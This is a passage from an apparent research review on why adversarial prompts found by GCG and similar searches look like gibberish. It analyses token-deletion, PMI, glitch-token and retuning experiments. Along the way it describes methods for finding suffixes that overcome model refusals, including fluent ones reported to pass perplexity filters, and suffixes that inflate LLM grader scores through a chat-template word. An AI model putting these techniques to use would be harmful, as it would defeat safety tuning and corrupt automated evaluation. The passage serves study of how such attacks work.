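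The estimate overrated some common tokens and underrated others that would have helped, most of them punctuation and formatting, so its errors did not simply favour strange tokens. Apparently, a token that looks ordinary can still have an embedding that is unusual in a way that affects the estimate. If other models have the same bias, the estimate is also an unlikely cause of the punctuation that fills many optimised strings. The punctuation would have to get in despite its low ranking, because it passes the exact check.

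The result also depends on chance and on the starting string. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting string, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text written by a language model did better than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of comparisons. A single optimised string is thus one of many that the search could have produced, and its exact tokens provide little evidence about the model.

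### Why most solutions are unreadable

Even a search with none of these flaws would probably return gibberish, because only a tiny fraction of possible strings are readable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, strings of ten tokens. If fluent text has a perplexity of 20, or about 20 likely tokens per position, then as a rough estimate only 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, of those strings are fluent.

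Suppose that one string in 10²⁰ makes the model produce the sentence about the moon, and that fluent strings are as likely to succeed as any others. Then about 10²⁷ strings work, but the expected number of fluent ones is 10¹³ ÷ 10²⁰, or one ten-millionth, so almost certainly no fluent string works.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the strings work. Even if all 10²⁷ of them work because of patterns the model learned from its training text, they would still look like nonsense.

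Fluency clearly makes a difference in many cases, contrary to the earlier assumption. A request to write about the moon over a harbour is much more likely to produce the target than ten random tokens are. If one fluent string in a million is on the right topic and one in a thousand of those works, there are 10,000 readable solutions, where the first calculation gave none.

However, unreadable solutions still outnumber readable ones by 10²³ to one. Even if every fluent string worked, only about one solution in 10¹⁴ would be fluent. Readable solutions are therefore a tiny minority whether or not the independence assumption holds, although the claim that none exist depends on it.

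The argument holds only if the search picks among solutions more or less at random. GCG searches for a low loss, so if readable solutions had the lowest loss, a good enough search would end at one of them despite their small number. It therefore matters whether garbled or readable strings reach a lower loss.

### Garbled prompts for given sentences

Cherepanova and Zou compared the two as part of a broad study of what GCG can make a model write. They collected 800 target texts, 200 from each of four sources, and searched for a 20-token prompt for each target on four chat models. They counted a prompt as successful if the model's answer contained the exact target text.

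| Target texts | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Sentences from emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |
| Toxic sentences | 81% | 77% | 55% | 42% |

Longer target texts were much harder to elicit. For texts of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91 per cent of the time on Vicuna 7B and 71 per cent on Llama 2 7B. For texts of more than 22 tokens, the success rates fell below 20 and 10 per cent respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the answer, after which the model increasingly follows what it has already written. On Llama 2 7B, lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on the Wikipedia sentences from 40 to 67 per cent.

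Targets to which the model already assigned high probability were easier to produce. The Wikipedia and toxic sentences had the lowest average perplexity and the highest success rates, although there was no clear trend among individual sentences. The search succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time when the targets were random strings of tokens. Toxic sentences were easier to produce than headlines. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety tuning does not extend to garbled prompts, but the low perplexity of the toxic sentences may explain the difference.

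A further test used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On 60 sentences about the books, the search succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent on the original model. The sentences also had a higher perplexity under the tuned version. These results show that garbled prompts work best when the model has learned to produce something like the target. Which outputs they can produce therefore depends on training, even if the prompts themselves resemble nothing in the corpus. However, part of the difficulty with random targets is mathematical. Without random sampling, each prompt produces only one answer, so 20-token prompts can reach only a small share of all possible strings longer than 20 tokens.

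Cherepanova and Zou compared the garbled prompts with a readable one, the instruction "Repeat this sentence" followed by the target. They measured the loss, which is the average negative log probability per target token. On Llama 2 7B, the loss for Wikipedia sentences was 0.60 after the garbled prompts and 1.90 after the instruction, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 55 and 15 per cent per token. The garbled prompts gave a lower loss on all four sets of targets and on both sizes of Llama 2. On Vicuna 7B, the instruction gave a lower loss on Wikipedia sentences (0.09, compared with 0.26 after the garbled prompts), headlines and emails. Cherepanova and Zou attribute the difference to Vicuna's extensive tuning on user-shared conversations.

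The Llama 2 result shows that a garbled string can beat a natural way of asking for the same output. Another readable prompt might do as well, since only one was tested for each target. That prompt may also have been at a disadvantage, because the loss penalises a chat model for opening with a polite phrase before repeating the sentence, even though the model has followed the instruction. In the Vicuna result, a readable solution has a lower loss than the strings that GCG found, so the search can end in gibberish even when a better readable solution exists.

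The successful prompts were fragile. Removing or replacing a single token made over 70 per cent of them fail, and changing two or more made over 90 per cent fail. Reordering at least four tokens broke over 95 per cent, and removing all punctuation left less than 3 per cent working. In the paper's summary of its contributions, less than 20 per cent of prompts survive the removal of one token, a stronger claim than the "over 70%" failure rate in its detailed results.

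The last figure can be explained by the number of tokens removed, so it isn't evidence that punctuation has a special effect on the model. Most of the prompts for Llama 2 contained punctuation, often several brackets or braces, so removing all of it usually means removing several tokens at once. Removing any two tokens already broke more than nine prompts in ten. This fragility does show that the search ends at a combination of tokens that depend closely on one another. A readable request usually has enough redundancy that a reader can still follow it with a word missing. But word-for-word reproduction is a strict standard, because an answer with one changed word counts as a complete failure.

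The strings still had some structure. Their perplexity was about as high as that of random tokens, but a token was slightly easier to predict from the one before it. On average, about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "Wikipedia" or "wiki", though the targets never contained either word.

### How many of the tokens are necessary

If most of the strange tokens were padding, the artefact explanation would account for most of the string. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are in *Mask-GCG*, using suffixes that overcome refusals. Each position in the suffix has an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 that scales the token's embedding. The loss includes a small penalty on these weights, so the weights of unhelpful tokens fall towards zero during the search. The method deletes those tokens, but restores them if the loss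 rises.

Few tokens were dispensable. In the version based on ordinary GCG, the method deleted an average of 4.1 per cent of the tokens from 20-token suffixes and 7.5 per cent from 30-token suffixes, with little change in the success rate. One suffix shrank from 30 tokens to 18, but this was exceptional. Some of the extra redundancy in the longer suffixes may come from the exclamation marks that Mu and colleagues used to pad them.

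Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete at least one token from 73 per cent of their strings. That figure looks very different from the ones above because it counts strings rather than tokens. Deleting one token out of ten from 73 per cent of strings removes 7.3 per cent of all tokens, or more if some strings lose more than one. Both results are compatible with strings that contain a little padding and consist mostly of tokens that the effect needs.

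The deletions did not make the suffixes readable either. Their median perplexity, measured with the older model GPT-2, fell from about 4,580 to 3,490. Mu and colleagues describe the shorter suffixes as more coherent, but a perplexity in the thousands is far above that of ordinary prose and typical of gibberish. Unused positions are therefore not the main reason the strings look odd.

An odd token can be necessary in a particular string even if the effect does not require odd tokens. Once the search has settled on 19 tokens, it may need an odd twentieth to complete the combination, even though a completely different, readable string would have worked just as well. Deletion tests cannot detect such alternatives because they only examine strings close to the one the search found.

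### Searches that favour fluent text

The direct test is to reward fluency and see whether the effect survives. The simplest way is to add the string's own improbability to the loss:

−log P(answer | prompt) − λ log P(prompt),

where λ sets the importance of fluency. Cardoso and colleagues tried an averaged version of this penalty in their search for text that activates internal features. On a set of 50 mostly difficult features, larger penalties led to weaker activation. Three raters also judged how clearly the resulting text showed the pattern that the feature responds to, and a moderate penalty made no noticeable difference. For GCG without a penalty, on the other hand, stronger activation went with more recognisable patterns. A string can thus be gibberish as a whole and still contain, in plain view, the word or theme that produces the effect.

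Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that the lack of a fluency term causes gibberish. They gave several algorithms the answer to a trivia question, such as "Roger Federer", and had them search for the question. The model was a version of Llama 3.2 1B tuned on such questions and answers. In 371 trials, the prompts that plain GCG found were almost completely unreadable, though they often made the answer more probable than the real question did.

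Their own method repeatedly proposes a small change to the question and accepts or rejects it at random, favouring changes that make the question and answer more probable together. It produced much more readable prompts, such as "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century" for Sebastian Vettel. The answers were slightly less probable after these prompts than after the real questions. Not all the prompts were good English. One, for a question about First World War alliances, was "was the and fought in ww1 together too?"

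Nando Tezoh and colleagues also varied the starting string, beginning some runs with a question written by a model they had trained to generate text backwards from the answer. This made GCG's prompts more fluent, but still far less fluent than real questions. The counting argument predicts this result, because a search that starts among readable strings will usually leave them if nothing keeps it there, since most of the available improvements are unreadable. With a fluency term, GCG stayed much closer to ordinary language from this start than from random tokens, although the answers became less probable. The same loss can therefore lead to quite different-looking strings depending on where the search begins.

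In these experiments, more fluent strings seemed somewhat less effective. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) compared search algorithms in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* and did not find this loss. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then used various algorithms to search for an instruction that would make the same model as likely as possible to write those numbers. Each algorithm ran five times for each of four animals, producing 20 prompts.

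| Prompt or method | Loss on the numbers | Improbability of the prompt, per token | Prompts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 2.80 | – |
| No instruction | 0.523 | – | – |
| GCG | 0.470 | 11.70 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with fluency term | 0.517 | 4.38 | 0 of 20 |
| AutoDAN | 0.511 | 9.45 | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 13.58 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 12.93 | 0 of 20 |
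| SALVE | 0.437 | 2.46 | 18 of 20 |

The third column gives the average negative log probability of the prompt's tokens, so GCG's 11.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 120,000 and SALVE's 2.46 to about 12. SALVE, introduced by Hu and colleagues, first optimises a set of raw vectors in place of an instruction, which avoids the difficulty of choosing among tokens. It then prompts the model to write out its instructions as text. It builds a prompt from the sentences the model generates, keeping the beginnings with the lowest loss at each stage. The resulting prompts were ordinary English, for instance a description of an assistant with "a profound love for cats", and they fitted the numbers better than any of the gibberish prompts.

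GCG swaps one token at a time, whereas PGD and GBDA adjust mixtures of tokens and gradually turn these into definite choices. The prompts from PGD and GBDA were even less probable than GCG's, so one-token swaps are not needed to produce gibberish. All three methods, however, use gradients to choose tokens without any reward for fluency.

Adding such a reward to GCG made the prompts more readable but almost useless, as their loss was close to that of no instruction at all. AutoDAN, a 2023 method by Zhu and colleagues, builds its string from left to right using both GCG's gradient information and the model's next-token predictions. In this test, its prompts were still very improbable and fitted the numbers poorly.

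SALVE's success in finding fluent prompts shows that these searches failed because of their methods, not because the task requires strange prompts. In any experiment where a fluency penalty weakens the effect, the penalty may have excluded the strings that work, or it may have made them harder to find for a method that moves by small swaps. A poor result from a single algorithm is not enough to tell which happened.

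The task does favour readable prompts in one respect. An English instruction produced the numbers, so Hu and colleagues can prove that no other prompt has a lower expected loss. The task's design therefore links fluency to success, and the counting argument's assumption that the two are independent fails. When the target is an arbitrary sentence, there is no guarantee that a readable prompt will do best, and Cherepanova and Zou's results on Llama 2 may be a case in which garbled strings have the advantage.

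There is also evidence that suffixes can overcome refusals without being garbled. LARGO, an earlier method on which Hu and colleagues partly based SALVE, likewise turns optimised vectors into text. Its inventors developed it to find such suffixes and reported that the results were fluent enough to pass filters that block improbable text. Fluent and garbled suffixes may not overcome refusals in the same way inside the model.

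## What the tokens owe to the training text

Researchers can most easily check whether a strange token reflects the training text when that text is labelled, because they can count how often each word occurs with each label. Researchers studying classifiers did this several years before GCG.

### Trigger words that match a dataset

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. The search used HotFlip's linear estimate, averaged over many inputs. One task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The models were trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which crowd workers wrote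 the hypotheses.

Adding a single word to the start of every hypothesis often ruined a model's accuracy. The table gives results for ESIM and DA, the two models used in the search.

| Correct label | Trigger word | ESIM accuracy, without and with the trigger | DA accuracy, without and with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5% → 0.03% | 89.5% → 0.15% |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.6% → 0.5% | 79.7% → 8.5% |
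| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3% → 73.3% | 84.8% → 70.9% |

With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, DA classified 99.4 per cent of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

To find out whether the dataset explained these words, Wallace and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word in the hypotheses and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]

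PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Suppose that a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, that 900 of these contradict their premise, and that a third of all hypotheses do. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.33, or 2.7, and the PMI is about 1. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, would score even higher by accident. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to each count. In this example, that lowers the common word's score to 0.84 and the rare word's to less than 0.01.

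The ten triggers that Wallace and colleagues list for contradiction all ranked in the top 3 per cent of words by pointwise mutual information with that label, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten triggers for neutral ranked in the top 2 per cent. The match was much looser for entailment, where half the triggers fell between the 22nd and 85th percentiles. Triggers for entailment also had little success. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise, and a fixed trigger cannot increase that overlap for every pair.

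They also ran the test in reverse, putting words with a very high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses without any search. DA's accuracy fell to 2.3 per cent with "no", 1.5 per cent with "tv" and 3.8 per cent with "naked". Counting words in the dataset was therefore enough to find working triggers. Because the words found by the search also resembled these high-PMI words, SNLI is the clearest early case of triggers that reflect a feature of the training data.

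Other work on SNLI supports this reading. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggested that the associations come from shortcuts crowd workers took when writing hypotheses. They found that these patterns are enough to classify about two thirds of SNLI correctly, twice the rate of guessing. *MINIMAL* (2021) reports that triggers built from hypotheses alone work as well as those built from both premise and hypothesis, so the trigger words do not seem to depend on comparison with the premise. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the triggers "nobody" and "never" are still among the strongest signs of contradiction for a model given only the hypothesis.

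However, the fall in accuracy may overstate the role of label statistics. Adding "nobody" to the start of a sentence can change its meaning, so a new answer is not always a mistake. This is harder to argue for "tv", but any unexpected noun adds something that the premise does not entail. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) includes a baseline of random triggers, in which "sisters" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0 to 0.6 per cent. The searched word "mars" reduced it to 0.1 per cent. If "sisters" is typical of random words, almost any inserted word would cause a similar fall on these pairs. Which wrong label the model chooses is then better evidence than how many errors it makes, because an irrelevant word should lead to "neutral", whereas "nobody" almost always led to "contradiction".

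### Patterns that word counts miss

PMI explained triggers much less well for SQuAD, a reading task in which the model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. Each trigger contained a fixed wrong answer, which was "new york" for "where" questions, and the search chose the words around it. "New york" alone, placed in front of the paragraph, fooled a model called BiDAF 16.9 per cent of the time. Adding the words the search had found, mostly repetitions of "where", raised this to 42.9 per cent.

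Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly words within four tokens of a real answer indicate the type of question. Some trigger words scored highly, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of any word before answers to "why" questions. Others, such as "bani" and "evergreen" in the trigger for "when" questions, never occur that close to a real answer. They also assembled 20 triggers for each type of question from the ten words with the highest PMI, but the best one for "where" questions succeeded 19.9 per cent of the time, little more than the answer with no trigger.

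In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to its question word. The triggers then succeeded in all cases for "who", "when" and "where", and in 96 per cent for "why". BiDAF had apparently learned to select a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where", and the triggers supplied one in a suitable context. That tendency could come from the training data even though counts of neighbouring words don't reveal it. A low PMI therefore rules out only the association that the researcher counted.

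Some triggers remain unexplained. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion from their search and found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. They did not compare these three words with the statistics of the reviews.

### The parts of a ten-token string

A language model has no short list of labels, so a study of adversarial strings needs other ways to connect their tokens with the model's output. Rakotonirina and colleagues used models whose training text is public, mainly Pythia-6.9B. They took passages of 35 to 80 tokens from Wikipedia, had the model continue each one, and searched for a ten-token string that produced exactly the same continuation. They ended up with 208 strings, whose continuations averaged 8.4 tokens.

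Two choices by Rakotonirina and colleagues limit what we can learn from these strings. They discarded every search that did not reproduce the continuation within 50 steps, so the collection may favour continuations that are easy to produce. They also excluded passages that the model continued much as the original article did, to avoid studying memorised text. This removed the cases in which a string would be most likely to lead back to a particular training document.

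They first deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2 per cent of the strings by an average of 2.6 tokens each, removing about a fifth of all tokens in the collection. The experiment gave uneven results on five other models.

| Model | Strings | Share with a removable token | Tokens removed per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | about 1.9 |
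| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 |

OLMo-7B-Instruct is the only one of these models tuned to follow instructions. Its strings lost about 4 per cent of their tokens, close to what Mu and colleagues found for 20-token suffixes on chat models. Padding may therefore be more common in strings for base models, but one tuned model is not enough to establish this.

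Rakotonirina and colleagues roughly classified digits, punctuation, pieces of code and characters outside the basic Latin set as non-linguistic. These made up 46.6 per cent of the deleted tokens but 24.1 per cent of those that remained, which supports the view that some of the strange tokens are padding. But far more tokens remained than were deleted, so the shortened strings still contained about two thirds of all the non-linguistic tokens. Padding therefore explains at most about a third of them.

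To find out what the remaining tokens contribute, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each one in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. For 76.4 per cent of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303, but the median was only 15, because some tokens had far more than others.

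Rakotonirina and colleagues call tokens with many substitutes fillers. Hundreds of unrelated tokens can take a filler's place. Key tokens have few substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning, as when "Irish" can replace "Ireland" or "Iran" can replace "Tehran". Non-linguistic tokens were more often fillers, with a median of 73.5 substitutes, compared with 9 for tokens that resembled language. A filler is a search artefact in the limited sense that some token must occupy the position, but the search could just as well have chosen a different one.

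Key tokens look more like features of the training data. One string contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends in "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues". In another string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed a statement about the largest city in Arizona into one about the largest city in Canada. Only about 3 per cent of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, as this one did. In 59 per cent of these cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word in the continuation than to the old word, which is a modest tendency.

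The four researchers also labelled tokens as important or unimportant after reading the string and its continuation. Tokens they considered important had a median of two substitutes, and the others had 15. People can therefore recognise many of the influential tokens in hindsight. Because the researchers knew the hypothesis and had seen the output, the result does not show that a reader could predict the output from the string.

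The final token is the most closely tied to the corpus. Deleting or replacing it almost always stopped the model from producing the continuation. This fits the pair counts from the Pile, where only the link between this token and the continuation resembled natural text. In ordinary prose, the word before a blank is often the best single clue to what fills it, so a search that has to make a particular first word probable would naturally find such a clue.

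The order of the earlier tokens matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens, the new continuations scored 0.03 for overlap with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place raised this only to 0.06. Shuffling may have such a large effect partly because it separates the pieces of words. The order also partly follows the corpus. Where a pair of neighbouring tokens occurred in the Pile in either order, the string had the more frequent order in 60.5 per cent of cases.

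None of these tests measures whether a keyword and a continuation occur in the same documents more often than chance. Rakotonirina and colleagues measured similarity of meaning with FastText, a separate set of word vectors, and used the Pile only to count neighbouring pairs. Counting pairs that are farther apart would be the closest equivalent to Wallace and colleagues' PMI test, and is possible because the training corpora of Pythia and OLMo are public.

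### The same tests on natural prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated these tests on the original Wikipedia passages, because the results would mean little if natural text behaved differently. They could remove at least one token from more than 99.5 per cent of the passages without changing the continuation, and on average they could remove 61 per cent of the tokens. Many of the shortened passages were no longer grammatical. They also contained fillers and key tokens, and shuffling damaged them about as much as it damaged the optimised strings.

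The passages were about four times as long as the strings, which leaves more room for redundancy. But 95 per cent of the passages had a removable token even among their last ten, compared with 73.2 per cent of the strings. A removable token therefore doesn't prove that a search put it there, since much of what people write is removable too. Optimised strings are, if anything, less redundant than prose, which is consistent with the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou observed.

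The control also weakens the idea that a model has a separate way of processing gibberish. The model seems to rely on the last token and a few keywords in both gibberish and natural text. A search that rewards only the output can drop the grammar that connects such words in natural text, because the model can often do without it. On this account, the strings look strange partly because they leave out most of what human readers need.

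### Rare tokens

Melamed, McCabe and Huang used the frequency of single tokens to study how optimised strings relate to the training corpus. They made strings on 17 open models with up to three billion parameters and on a small model they trained on simple children's stories. They gave the small model a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words so that its strings could not contain word fragments.

When every token was a word, the strings became easier to read, but they were still ungrammatical and made no more sense. For a sentence about Tom and his friends playing in the grass, the search returned a list beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom". The broken words in other optimised strings therefore come from the vocabulary that the model's developers chose.

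Melamed, McCabe and Huang then deleted each token in turn and measured how much the KL divergence rose. One token usually mattered far more than the others. In the string about Tom, removing the final full stop raised the divergence by 16.2, while removing "Bee", the next most influential token, raised it by 2.8. Across all the models, the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, and nouns were the largest group overall. Natural prompts showed the same pattern. In the original sentence about Tom, the full stop was also the most influential token, and removing it raised the divergence by 14.8.

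The strings differed from natural prompts in how often their tokens occur in the training text. Melamed, McCabe and Huang could check this for the story model and Pythia-1.4B, and in both cases the optimised strings contained more rare tokens. They also calculated the normalised entropy of the tokens used across all the strings. If token i makes up a share pᵢ of the tokens, and there are K different tokens, this is

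−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K.

This measure equals 1 if every token is equally common and falls as a few tokens come to dominate. For Pythia, it was 0.93 for the optimised strings and 0.80 for the natural prompts. For the story model, the figures were 0.90 and 0.71.

Optimised strings contain more rare tokens than natural prompts do. This is good evidence that they do not follow the word frequencies of natural language, but it does not show that the search prefers rare tokens, because most tokens in any large vocabulary are rare. Suppose that there are 50,000 tokens and that the nth most common occurs 1/n as often as the most common. The top 1,000 then account for about two thirds of all running text, but only 2 per cent of the vocabulary. A search that chose tokens uniformly at random would pick one of these 1,000 only 2 per cent of the time, so its strings would also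 contain more rare tokens than natural prompts. To show a preference, an experimenter would have to compare optimised strings with random draws from the same vocabulary.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang used simple classifiers, known as probes, to recognise optimised strings from a few activations. The same kind of probe could hardly tell natural prompts from randomly generated ones. This is surprising if the random prompts were strings of random tokens, which should be at least as easy to recognise as optimised strings. If the baseline is sound, the probes detected something specific to optimisation, not just unusual text.

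In most layers, setting the most distinctive activations to zero disrupted the model's ten most likely next tokens about as much for the optimised strings as for the other prompts, although the first and last layers of some models were exceptions. The researchers had expected a larger effect on the optimised strings. An activation can thus identify optimised strings reliably without being especially important to how they work.

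In a further test, the researchers converted each layer's activations into a provisional prediction of the next token. In instruction-tuned models, an optimised string and its natural counterpart gave similar predictions in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, the predictions tended to differ more at the start but also converged at the end. Some of this convergence was inevitable, because the researchers searched for strings that gave the same output and discarded those that did not match well enough. Its lateness is more informative, because it shows that rare tokens can take the model through unusual intermediate states and still lead to an ordinary prediction.

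### Under-trained tokens

Melamed, McCabe and Huang conjectured that under-trained rare tokens give the search a stronger signal. This idea draws on research into "glitch tokens", which Rumbelow and Watkins described in 2023. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", caused bizarre behaviour in some GPT models.

Some tokens hardly ever appear in the training text because developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, and often from different text. The standard method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours. A username that appears thousands of times in the text used for the vocabulary can become a single token, which will be very rare in training if the developers then leave that source out of the training text. The method also keeps the shorter pieces it merges, and some of these almost never appear on their own.

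*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents an automatic way to find these tokens. In many models, a token's embedding changes noticeably only when the token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, its embedding stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by embedding size, using a related measure for models that share one set of embeddings between input and output. They then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent with prompts asking the model to repeat them, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent.

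Land and Bartolo's results count against the conjecture for Pythia, one of the two models for which Melamed, McCabe and Huang had frequency data. They confirmed only 14 under-trained tokens in a larger Pythia model, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Pythia has so few because its vocabulary was built from the Pile, the same corpus used to train it. OLMo, which uses nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on a different corpus, has 178 under-trained tokens. Fourteen tokens are too few to explain why the tokens in Pythia's strings are generally rare. A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true, because the size of an embedding varies smoothly with a token's frequency and a token can be poorly learned without failing the repetition test. The story model may also have more badly learned words, because 46,000 different words is a lot for simple children's stories.

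The arithmetic of GCG gives another reason for doubt, because ordinary tokens should usually fill its shortlist ahead of under-trained ones. If the embedding e_v of a candidate token is close to zero, the linear estimate (e_v − e_x) · g is about −e_x · g for any under-trained token v. It measures the benefit of removing the old token and contains almost no information about the new one. GCG shortlists the tokens with the most negative estimates, and ordinary tokens with larger embeddings can have much more negative estimates than this. The signal from an under-trained token should therefore be weak in models such as Pythia and Llama 2. The token's true effect could still be large, because these models rescale their activations in each layer, but GCG measures that effect only for tokens on the shortlist.

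Evidence from Llama 2 points the other way. Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, counted the tokens in a large collection of optimised strings and found that certain kinds kept recurring, including brackets and other punctuation, pieces of the markers that separate the two sides of a conversation, and glitch tokens. Five long tokens recurred in the Llama 2 strings, including "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", and "oreferrer", a fragment of web code. Land and Bartolo independently list both as examples of under-trained tokens in the same model, where they confirmed 20 such tokens out of 32,000.

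Five randomly chosen tokens would include at least one of those 20 only about once in 300 attempts. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Geiping and colleagues listed only long tokens and under-trained tokens are often long, but the overlap is still striking. It suggests that under-trained tokens are useful in some strings for Llama 2. It does not show that they give the search a stronger signal, since they might reach the shortlist no more often than other tokens but do well in the exact check. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by recording how often under-trained tokens enter the shortlist and how often they pass the check, then repeat the search without them.

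When Geiping and colleagues barred the search from using tokens that come from computer code, one type of string became harder to find, but the search still succeeded. They saw no evidence that the recurring strategies in their strings were necessary. A token may therefore appear often because it makes a working string easier to find, even though strings without it would also work on the model.

### A word traced to the tuning format

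The pieces of conversation markers in Llama 2's strings suggest a connection to tuning, because developers use these markers to format the example conversations they give the model. Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) tested such a connection in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* by changing the format and retuning a model.

One study examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct grades school essays. It found a direction in the model's activations that predicted a high grade, then used GCG to search for 20-token suffixes that moved the activations in that direction, and deleted tokens that contributed little. The three best suffixes from ten searches were mostly recognisable words of praise, and all three contained the same ordinary English word near the beginning. Removing this word greatly reduced the rise in grades, even on a different model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

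The word has no obvious connection to the quality of an essay, but Llama's chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking in each turn, uses it to label messages from the person talking to the model. Yamamura and Ganguli suspected that the model treated the words after it as that person's opinion of the essay and followed that opinion. Replacing the words of praise with their opposites lowered the grades, which is consistent with this explanation.

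To test the explanation, the researchers tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B twice, using the same set of about two million conversations and identical settings. One run used the original template, which labels the speaker with an ordinary word. The other replaced that word with a new token that occurred nowhere else, so the model never learned to treat the word as a sign of who was speaking. The three suffixes raised grades far less on the model with the changed template.

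This is stronger evidence than any of the frequency counts because the two models had the same pretraining and differed only in the template. The word's influence came at least partly from a pattern in the tuning text. That pattern counts as a data feature in the sense used here, since the label helps a model predict what kind of text follows. However, the developers inserted the label into every conversation, so the feature is very artificial and is not evidence about patterns in the pretraining corpus.

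The experiment has other limits. The changed template drastically reduced the effect but did not clearly eliminate it, and Yamamura and Ganguli tuned only one model in each condition. They also tested only the old suffixes, and a new search on the second model might have found another word that worked just as well. The result explains why these strings worked, but does not show whether the model became harder to influence in general. Yamamura and Ganguli propose studying suffixes made for models with revised templates.

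### Counts and retraining

A corpus count can show that a token and an output occur together in the training text, but the model may not have learned its response from those occurrences. The word "they" often precedes "attack" in English, but so do many other words, and the model may respond to "they" because of grammar it learned from millions of other sentences. Finding a document that contains both the keywords and the continuation would not show that the model learned the response from that document. Replacing tokens in the string shows which ones the model uses, but not where it learned to use them.

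A model trained to generate suffixes does better if it is first pretrained on natural text (96 per cent, against 74 per cent without pretraining). This is only weak evidence that the suffixes contain patterns from that text, because pretraining may simply help the generator process the requests it writes suffixes for.

Retraining a model on altered text would directly test whether a string's effect comes from the training data. For a string with the keyword "antibodies", an experimenter could swap that word with an unrelated one throughout part of the corpus, then train the model again from the beginning. If the string depends on the association between "antibodies" and its usual topic, it should lose its effect, and a string with the unrelated word in place of "antibodies" should gain some. Neither Rakotonirina and colleagues nor Melamed, McCabe and Huang altered a corpus this way. Retraining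 a large model would be very expensive, but Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained their story model on a single graphics processor.

A test that removes an association from the training corpus needs a second model as a control, retrained on the unaltered corpus from different random weights. An optimised string is fragile and may fail on any new model, so it would suggest that the string relied on the association only if the string lost more of its effect on the model trained on the altered corpus. Yamamura and Ganguli included a similar control by also tuning a new model with the original template. A new search on both models would then show whether the removed association was the only way to produce the output or just the first one the search found.

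## Unreadable strings that carry meaning

Corpus counts start with a string's tokens and are used to look for their source in the training text. Two studies instead started with a readable text, searched for an unreadable string that could replace it, and examined how much of the meaning survived. The original text is available, so we can compare it with the string word by word.

### From KL divergence to maximum likelihood

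The garbled string about star formation came from the first of these studies, in which Melamed and colleagues searched for a prompt p that imitates a readable prompt p*. They estimated the KL divergence between the two from n answers that the model had given to p*:

KL ≈ (1/n) [log P(d₁ | p*) + … + log P(dₙ | p*)] − (1/n) [log P(d₁ | p) + … + log P(dₙ | p)]

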